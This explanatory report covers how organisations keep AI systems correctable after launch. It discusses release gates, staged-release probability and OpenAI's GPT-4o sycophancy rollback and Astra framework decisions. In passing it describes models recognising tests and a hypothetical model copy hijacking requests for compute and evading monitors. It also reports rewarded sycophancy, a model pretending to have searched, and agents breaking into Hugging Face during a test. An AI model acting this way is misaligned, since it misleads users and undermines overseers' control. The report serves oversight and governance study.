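# Release gates, incident thresholds and procurement questions: how organisations keep AI systems correctable after launch

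## What it takes to correct an AI system after launch

An AI system is correctable after launch if its developer, its buyer or a regulator can still restrict, repair or withdraw it, or roll it back to an earlier version, when something goes wrong. This depends partly on technology, above all on who holds the files that make up the system. It also depends on who watches for trouble, who has the authority to act, and what customers lose if the system stops.

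AI systems range from hiring software to driverless cars, but many of the best known run on large language models. These are programs that produce text, code or actions on a computer in response to a request. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model, setting the values of billions of numbers called weights, then tests it and launches it, usually on computers the developer owns or rents. Customers use the model through a chat window or an API, which lets other companies' software send it requests.

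Testing before launch catches many faults but not all. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives several reasons. The range of possible uses is too wide to test, and some dangers appear only when a model is exposed to real attackers or other software. Users also find ways to get more out of a model months after release, for instance by connecting it to new tools. And a model might recognise a test and behave well for its duration. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from OpenAI, reports how often a model classed transcripts as tests rather than real use. It did so for at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests and about 5% of real conversations. This ability makes a clean test result harder to trust, though it doesn't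 show that a model behaves differently when tested.

AI researchers often call a model "corrigible" if it is disposed to accept correction, for instance by not resisting retraining or shutdown. Whether an organisation can correct the model is a separate question. A model that accepts correction can stay in service because nobody at the company has the authority to withdraw it, and a company can have a working off switch for a model that would resist if it could. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of national AI policy, Tran (2026) calls the organisational side "authoritative corrigibility". It requires that evidence of a fault can reach a body with the power to demand a response and carry out the correction. Tran adds that a workable alternative must still exist, since a public service that cannot function without its supplier's model has little use for a legal right to drop it.

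### The corrections a developer can make

A deployment correction is any action that limits or reverses a deployment after launch. O'Brien and colleagues sort the options into five groups:

- Limits on users. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or turns the rule around and keeps only an approved list of customers.
- Limits on frequency. The developer caps the prompts a user can send per hour, the calls the model can make to other software, or the total number of users or applications.
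- Limits on capabilities. The developer filters out dangerous outputs such as malware, shortens the text the model can take in at once, stops customers from fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data), or tries to train a dangerous ability away. O'Brien and colleagues caution that one common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability.
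- Limits on uses. The developer bans high-stakes applications, cuts the model off from tools such as web browsing, or offers only a narrower version.
- Shutdown. The developer withdraws the model from the market, cuts power to the machines that run it, or destroys it. A moratorium can then block any relaunch until an independent review approves one.

Developers can mix these. An approved list, for example, lets a hospital or an energy company keep its access while everyone else loses it.

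Shutting down an AI system is technically simple, but it can become commercially difficult as other companies come to rely on the system. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before other products could depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more once a model is built into thousands of other firms' software, because withdrawing it would break those products and send customers to competitors who may be less careful.

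### Preparation, monitoring, execution, follow-up

O'Brien and colleagues borrow their procedure from cybersecurity, where companies rehearse their response to a break-in before one happens. It has four stages.

Preparation means working out what could go wrong, setting the thresholds that trigger a correction, and deciding who may order one. In one example, evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen triggers an emergency meeting, after which only safety-critical customers keep the model and everyone else goes back to the previous generation. Customers also need to be prepared, with a fallback (an older model, ordinary software or human staff) and a contract that permits the developer to interrupt the service.

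The authority to act can be spread widely, as at Toyota, where any worker on the production line can stop the line by pulling the Andon cord. Some responses need no human decision, and sometimes there is no time for one. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault.

During monitoring, the developer retests the live model, screens its inputs and outputs, and collects reports from users, outside researchers and the press. Staff then have to separate real incidents from false alarms. The alarm threshold must be low enough to catch real incidents, but not so low that people learn to ignore the alarms.

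Execution begins once staff confirm a serious incident. They alert the authorities, contain the damage and then look for a repair. Disabling one account may be enough to contain a misuse case. But if the user has already circulated a pathogen design, restricting the model won't undo that and can at most prevent another such incident.

Follow-up covers repairing the system, testing it before relaunch, notifying customers and reviewing the root cause. A contract that guarantees minimum uptime can push a developer to relaunch too early, so the paper recommends exceptions for emergencies.

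One of the paper's invented scenarios covers the whole sequence in one night. At one in the morning, a model begins to give replies unrelated to users' prompts. An automatic limit, set at 3% unsatisfactory replies, suspends the service for all but essential customers. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the leader of the security team consults the plan and orders a full shutdown. Investigators find the cause only after the shutdown. One copy of the model had been hijacking requests meant for other copies in order to gain computing power. The scenario also shows how the two kinds of corrigibility are connected, since a developer could no longer correct a model that evaded its monitors or copied itself to machines elsewhere. It is weak evidence, though, because the paper, written in 2023, proposes a process and leaves open whether any company would follow it under commercial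 pressure.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a similar provision in the playbook of suggested actions for its AI Risk Management Framework. Item MANAGE 2.4, on NIST's *Manage* page, calls for working mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes do not match their intended use. NIST lists circumstances that may require this, including risks above the organisation's tolerance, repairs it cannot make, and approaching dangers that nobody can fix in time. It suggests that organisations regularly review their incident thresholds for deactivation, preserve material for investigators, look for root causes, and set criteria for putting a repaired system back into service.

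MANAGE 2.4 leaves every threshold to the organisation. It gives no number of injuries, error rate or deadline that an outsider could use to judge when a system should have been stopped. NIST also describes the playbook's suggestions as voluntary and is now revising the framework itself. MANAGE 2.4 is not binding by itself, but it can help a company that wants a shutdown procedure or give a buyer wording for a contract.

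### Four instruments and what they can stop

A release gate is a point before or during release at which a system may go forward only if it meets stated conditions. It can stop a launch or keep a limited launch from expanding. Problems are easiest to correct before launch, when no one yet depends on the system. Several AI developers have included gates in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out the safeguards required at dangerous levels of ability. Once a model is out, a gate can block only the next stage of its release or the next version.

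After launch, the incident threshold sets how severe an event must be before someone is obliged to report, investigate, restrict or stop the system. If the only duty is to report, a regulator learns of the event, but the system keeps running unless somebody also has the power and the will to intervene. If the definition of an incident leaves out near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, the duty begins only after the damage.

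A procurement questionnaire is a set of written questions that a buyer requires a supplier to answer before purchase. The answers can lead the buyer to call off that sale, but they give the buyer more control after signing only if the buyer writes them into the contract as rights to be notified of changes, to return to the earlier version, and to leave. Other customers benefit only if the supplier changes the product for everyone.

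In an audit, someone outside the responsible team examines the system against stated criteria. An audit can happen before launch or years later, and it can find faults that the developer missed or preferred not to look for. Auditors rarely control the system, so an audit stops a deployment only when a law, contract or company rule requires someone to act on the findings.

### Hosted models and open weights

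All of this depends on someone still having control of the system. With a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls, one change can apply to every user. The developer can add a filter, close an account or return to an older model, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it rolled back an update to GPT-4o. The developer has less control over a copy that a partner company runs, and none over a copy made from stolen weights. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to require partners by contract to carry out corrections.

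A developer that publishes open weights deliberately gives up this control. Anyone can download the files, run them privately and train them further, and the developer cannot take them back. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

In July 2025, OpenAI was within a week of its planned release of an open-weight model when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a delay for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". In a post reproduced in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025), he explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI's Aidan Clark also said that the model "can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The company released the model in two sizes on 5 August,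 about three weeks later than planned, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*. The smaller one can run on a good ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Because OpenAI could not correct the model after release, its tests had to cover what other people might do to it later. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI's staff simulated an attacker by training the larger model to comply with unsafe requests, then training it further on biology and hacking. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version stayed below the "High" level of danger in the company's safety framework. Outside reviewers of the method made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent, and the changes it describes were to the tests, the analyses and the write-up.

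OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models in general. It first compared its model with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the assessment, and OpenAI concluded that its own model added little to what anyone could already download. The reasoning is fair up to a point, but a gate of this kind becomes less strict each time a competitor releases an open model, even if nobody decides to relax it.

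### The arithmetic of staged release

Staged release means opening a system to successively larger groups or wider uses, with a decision between stages on whether to continue. OpenAI popularised the term in 2019, when it published the weights of GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. The meaning has since loosened, as the forum post *Staged release* recounts. For hosted models, the term now covers almost any limited launch, whether with fewer users, fewer features or a weaker version. Engineers use a stricter form called the canary rollout. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes it as a gradual widening with automatic criteria for continuing and triggers for rolling back.

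How much a stage can reveal is a matter of simple probability. Suppose a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, and that conversations are independent of one another. The chance of at least one failure in n conversations is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations:

| Conversations in the stage | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
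| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63.2% |
| 300,000 | 95.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

A stage of 10,000 conversations will therefore miss this failure about nine times in ten, while a full launch of ten million conversations should produce about 100 cases. If no failures appear in those 10,000 conversations, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure is rarer than about one in 3,300. The table also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the monitors catch only half, the stage must be twice as long, about 600,000 conversations, for the same 95% chance of detecting the failure.

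The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that failures are independent across conversations. Suppose the same average rate comes from one user in 100,000, for whom the model fails every time. A stage with 100 users who hold 100 conversations each still contains 10,000 conversations, but it reveals the failure only if such a user is among the hundred. The chance of that is about 0.1%, not 9.5%. Early users may also differ from later ones. Enthusiasts and selected business customers seldom behave like teenagers in distress or criminals, so even a large stage can contain none of the conversations that matter. A developer can raise the chance of seeing a failure well above the figure in the table by inviting skilled attackers into the first stage.

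*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) accounts for differences in risk between queries by giving each one its own probability of producing the bad behaviour, p_i. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), and a few queries often account for much of it. The researchers estimate these probabilities, some of them tiny, even for queries that normally get a safe answer, then extrapolate from the largest values to a bigger deployment. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to help decide whether to worry, but too coarse to set the length of a stage. The method also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source.

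The developer may also misjudge the rate itself. In a study that drew on about 1.3 million conversations, Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations from an earlier model with its successor and compared the resulting forecasts with the rates in live use. The models were already public when the researchers made these forecasts, but for the latest one, GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the live figures. For one misbehaviour, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2. A stage of 10,000 conversations would have about a 16% chance of showing the problem at the predicted rate, but a 97% chance at the true rate. Most of the error came from differences between the replay and the live service, so a real stage has an advantage over a simulation here. Neither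 helps much with the rarest events. The researchers note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million, and by the formula, the chance is the same 9.5%.

Developers also have to decide when to stop looking for failures that nobody has thought of. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapt a method that statisticians use to estimate how many animal species they have yet to see. Their procedure tracks an upper limit on the probability that the next output contains a new type of failure. The developer picks a tolerance, say one in 1,000, and a confidence level, and may stop testing once the limit falls below the tolerance. The guarantee holds however often the developer checks the limit. Repeated checks would invalidate an ordinary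 confidence limit, because a developer who stops on the first good day may be relying on a lucky result. The basic method requires independent draws from a fixed pattern of use. An extension handles known differences between the test sample and real use, but not uses that nobody foresaw.

Even when a staged release doesn't reveal a fault, it reduces harm because fewer people encounter the fault while the stage lasts. *Staged release* doubts that staging adds much when a new model is only slightly more capable than those already available and the developer's other safeguards are good. That doubt is reasonable, but the requirement for good safeguards is demanding, and according to the paper no developer yet met it.

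### Five questions for any case

An organisation can own every one of these instruments and still deploy exactly what it would have deployed without them. Five questions help to tell the difference:

1. What condition had someone written down beforehand?
2. Who could stop the system?
3. What signal arrived?
4. What changed, and how fast?
5. Would it have changed anyway?

The written condition for OpenAI's open-weight model was the "High" level in the company's framework. Only OpenAI could stop the release, and only until the first download. When the company delayed the launch by about three weeks, Altman cited a need for more testing and review but named no particular test result.

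The fifth question is the hardest, since companies also change their products because of bad press, lost customers or a newer model that was already due. An answer needs evidence from before the decision, such as a dated plan, a threshold that the system demonstrably crossed, or a similar system that went ahead without the instrument. Here OpenAI had a dated plan and abandoned it, so the delay was real. Its effect on the model people downloaded is much less clear, because OpenAI reports that the tests did not show the model crossing the threshold, and its model card identifies no changes to the weights resulting from the extra weeks.

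## OpenAI's 2025 rollback of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. OpenAI first published a short account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May and explains how the update got through review.

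OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users on Friday. Complaints started at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying exchange, in which a user reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

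OpenAI's staff monitored feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday to act. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How the update passed review

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, making each one by training the existing model further. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The signals cover several criteria, including correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

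The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer leads by 0.3 − 0.8w. Training therefore favours flattery once w exceeds 0.375, even though the primary signal's scores have not changed.

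The ratings may be only part of the explanation. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes contributed. It had tested each one separately and found it beneficial before combining them. It also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse. Georgetown Law notes that Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, blamed the launch system message for some unintended behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that the company had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

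Before launch, the update went through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Hands-on checks by experienced staff, known internally as "vibe checks". Some testers said the model felt "slightly off".
- Safety evaluations. These could block a launch, but they concentrated on harm by malicious users, with some questions on suicide and health. OpenAI mentions no failure here. It used its tests for false statements and deception mainly to track progress, and no launch test measured sycophancy.
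- A small A/B test, in which some users received the new version so that OpenAI could compare their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. They seemed to like it.

The A/B test was a small staged release, and a larger one wouldn't have helped. A flattering answer counted as a success if it pleased the person who received it, so testing on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the winning version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back daily. By then, the rate of return was an important metric for the ChatGPT team.

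OpenAI already had some reason to doubt that measure. In an earlier study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is only a correlation, and people in difficulty may turn to a chatbot more often. Still, a rise in daily use isn't by itself evidence that an update is good for people.

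OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' unease, a subjective impression, was reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". By the company's account, some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and that, according to three employees, the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test. Even so, the newspaper's version makes the decision look worse, because it would mean that people in the company had correctly identified the fault before launch.

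In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the people who had used the model. He is right, though a company that let every uneasy tester block a launch would release very little. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could confirm or refute the testers' complaint, and no rule that delayed the launch until someone built one. Such a test was not hard to obtain, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and sycophancy already went against OpenAI's own Model Spec.

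### What the rollback did and did not correct

The rollback began three days after the rollout ended, which is fast for a product with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI could act this quickly because it ran the model itself, had the previous version available, and had people with the authority to act paying attention over a weekend. It could also change the system prompt as a quicker, weaker correction while it prepared the full one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that a system prompt is easy to change but affects a model's answers less than further training does.

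The speed of the rollback also depended on the kind of fault. The sycophancy was so crude that it was obvious within hours, and users were mocking it in public. Few people wanted to keep the new version, so OpenAI lost little by removing it. In its two accounts, the company doesn't mention an incident threshold, such as a number of complaints or a test score. Staff made a judgement based on the reaction. The episode therefore shows that OpenAI could reverse an update quickly when the fault was conspicuous and unpopular, but it is much weaker evidence of how the company would handle faults that are subtle or that users enjoy.

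The rollback left a milder form of sycophancy in place. OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG internally. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. The company kept GG because going back further would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Developers that bundle many changes into each update will often face this choice, because they cannot roll back the bad change without losing the good ones.

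Warnings had come earlier, in March, when Altman and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for signs of distress, so OpenAI couldn't tell how common such conversations were. The newspaper later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases don't establish how much any particular version contributed, but they extend well beyond the four or five days HH was live.

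A rollback also cannot undo advice that people have already received. In July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking who had approved the update and how OpenAI had informed the users who received the sycophantic replies.

### What the lawsuits allege about release testing

Seven lawsuits concern an earlier decision, the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. Two legal groups filed them in California on 6 November 2025 on behalf of users who had died or suffered psychological harm. One of the groups, Tech Justice Law Project (2025), alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week to launch before Google's Gemini, and ignored internal warnings that the model was sycophantic.

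Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contrasts that week with more than six months of safety testing for the earlier GPT-4. It alleges that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time, and that the company sent out launch party invitations before safety testing had begun. It also cites a Financial Times report in which a person involved in testing GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months. Florida made similar claims about the one-week evaluation in a June 2026 lawsuit, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

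All of these remain allegations. Eight more states sued in October 2026 over ChatGPT's safety more generally, and Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that their claims remain unproven in court. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI has defended its safety measures and says it is still improving them.

If the one-week figure is accurate, it suggests that OpenAI put a launch date ahead of its release gate. A longer test might still have missed the sycophancy, because testers can spend six months on a model without measuring what later goes wrong. The plaintiff in the Lines case says that GPT-4o reinforced his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt in late March 2025, about four weeks before the faulty update. If that is true, the fault was already present in versions that OpenAI considered normal, and withdrawing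 HH didn't fix it.

### The promises and the later record

In its second account, OpenAI promised to change how it approves updates:

- It would treat behaviour problems, such as hallucination (making false statements), deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It would do so on indirect or qualitative evidence, even when A/B results looked good.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
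- In some cases it would add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before launch.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add sycophancy tests to the launch process.
- It would better measure how closely models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them. OpenAI's later system cards, which report the safety tests on each model, give more detail but are still the company's own account.

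The sycophancy tests are the best-documented change. In the card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model that replaced it, where lower is better. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying users. OpenAI doesn't state in the card's section on sycophancy what score would have blocked the launch.

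OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in GPT-5's training. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that this kind of training could eventually teach models to flatter people in ways they don't notice, though it accepts that less blatant flattery is a large improvement for now. The concern is reasonable, because if the training score and the tests miss the same kinds of flattery, a model that learns them will still score well on both.

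OpenAI was slower to test for the problems of vulnerable users. In May it had written that people's use of ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" needed great care. Yet GPT-5 launched in August without specific tests for unhealthy emotional reliance or for responses to users who show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from October, introduced both and applied them retrospectively to the August model:

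| Test (share of acceptable answers) | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August figures don't represent ordinary conversations, and the improvement looks larger than it would on a random sample. But without the tests, OpenAI would have had no score on these problems that could block the August launch.

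OpenAI may also be testing more widely before launch. For GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). This resembles the alpha phase, although selected partners may not behave like ordinary ChatGPT users.

The promise to block launches is the most important one and the hardest to check. An August 2026 update to ChatGPT tested that promise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor on an evaluation of long simulated conversations about self-harm. The difference was statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway because experiments with live users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate the discrepancy.

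This uncomfortably resembles April 2025, when OpenAI also let a favourable online result outweigh a warning from another kind of test. This time OpenAI checked for harmful answers as well as approval, and it published the warning, as it had promised to do with known limitations. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, so a worse score on them need not mean more harm in ordinary use. But serious conversations about self-harm are rare, and a limited online experiment can easily miss a rare failure. OpenAI had promised to act on imperfect evidence even when A/B tests looked good, but here it relied on the online tests.

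OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can formally block even internal use of a model. OpenAI introduced these evaluations for systems with dangerous hacking abilities. The system cards' discussions of sycophancy and mental health give no example of an update that OpenAI held back because testers disliked how it behaved, which would be better evidence of formal blocks covering ChatGPT's personality.

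### Withdrawing a model that people want to keep

Few users wanted the April update back, but many were attached to GPT-4o itself. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Some users found the new model colder and felt that they had lost a friend. Within days, Altman conceded that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much people valued GPT-4o (quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*), and the company let Plus subscribers switch back.

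On Tuesday 12 August, five days after the launch, Altman announced that GPT-4o would again appear by default in the model menu for all paying users. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) gives the dates. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that he also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

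By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-4o, the model it restored, was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement, GPT-5. That October, an outside comparison by Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. There were still reasons to bring GPT-4o back. Some subscribers had built their work around it, and losing it suddenly could distress people who were attached to it. But those people may include the ones its flattery harmed most, so their protests are a poor guide to whether it was good for them.

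OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report 800 million weekly users, so this is about 1.2 million people. The company also had a commercial reason to listen to these users. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

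OpenAI's second attempt to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had asked for, along with controls over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said it wanted to focus on the models most people used. In the announcement, OpenAI did not give sycophancy or any other safety problem as a reason.

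OpenAI didn't say how many people the 0.1% figure represented. It had restored GPT-4o only for paying users, so if the total included free users, who couldn't choose the model, the share among those who could was higher. Even so, the remaining group was small, and six months of alternatives and gradual migration had made removing GPT-4o much easier than in August.

The retirement was also incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and that developers kept access through the API. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users were already building their own versions before the February deadline. As long as OpenAI sold the model to developers, people who were determined to keep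 talking to it had a way to do so.

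## OpenAI's Astra models: a threshold crossed and a release cancelled

Between September and November 2026, OpenAI made three release decisions about Astra, its most capable line of models. It released GPT-6 Astra even though the model had reached the highest danger level in the company's safety framework. It cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model behaved in tests. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

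### How the Preparedness Framework works

OpenAI sets out its release gate in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company tracks three areas of ability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research).

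Each area has two capability thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, while a model at the Critical level creates a new kind. For cybersecurity, the two levels work as follows:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
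| Before outside release | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The same |
| During development | Security controls, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Sufficient safeguards whatever the release plans. Development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards and controls that meet a Critical standard |

Before a covered release, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. They set an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, but a score alone doesn't determine whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges that from all the evidence. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, and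 the risk that remains. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair, can reject its advice, and can decide without it. The board of directors may reverse a decision. The group therefore cannot stop a release by itself, and nobody outside OpenAI has a vote.

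The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions partly limit the problem that arose with OpenAI's open-weight model, where each new competing release made the gate easier to pass.

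### The August delay and the Critical rating

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it improved the isolation of its training systems and expanded monitoring. Soon after the incident, OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level. It resumed smaller-scale work under tighter controls but held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra. On 28 August, it restarted the large run it had paused.

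Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI also disclosed that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections.

The rating rests partly on experiments with real software. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes how its security experts gave the model a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised without offering ideas. Astra built a working attack on a web browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to gain full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary account, within 12 hours.

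Irregular, an outside security lab, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, while the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that finding to argue for a High rating, but it chose Critical, which carries extra obligations. This is decent evidence that the company didn't lower the rating to suit the launch.

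It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule for Critical models. The framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only some training, let smaller work continue, and lifted the pause on the large run before announcing the rating. It may have considered the necessary safeguards specified by then. However, the 2025 framework also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the launch, mentions an update. Outsiders can therefore read what OpenAI did for Astra, but they have no earlier Critical standard to compare it with.

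The break-in caused the two-week pause, but the threshold probably had more influence on what followed. The threshold required safeguards during development, and OpenAI tightened its controls again once it suspected that Astra might be Critical.

### Internal use and the phased release

Some of those controls applied inside the company, because a model that can attack computer systems could do damage before any customer has access to it. OpenAI introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model respects its instructions and limits and must take place before internal use. A period of restricted use followed before staff more widely could use Astra as a coding agent. Automated monitors watched all work in which Astra used tools, and could page a person with the power to stop it. OpenAI also paused work that didn't yet comply with the new rules. In its account of these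 controls, OpenAI gives no pass mark for the blocking evaluation and doesn't say whether any version failed.

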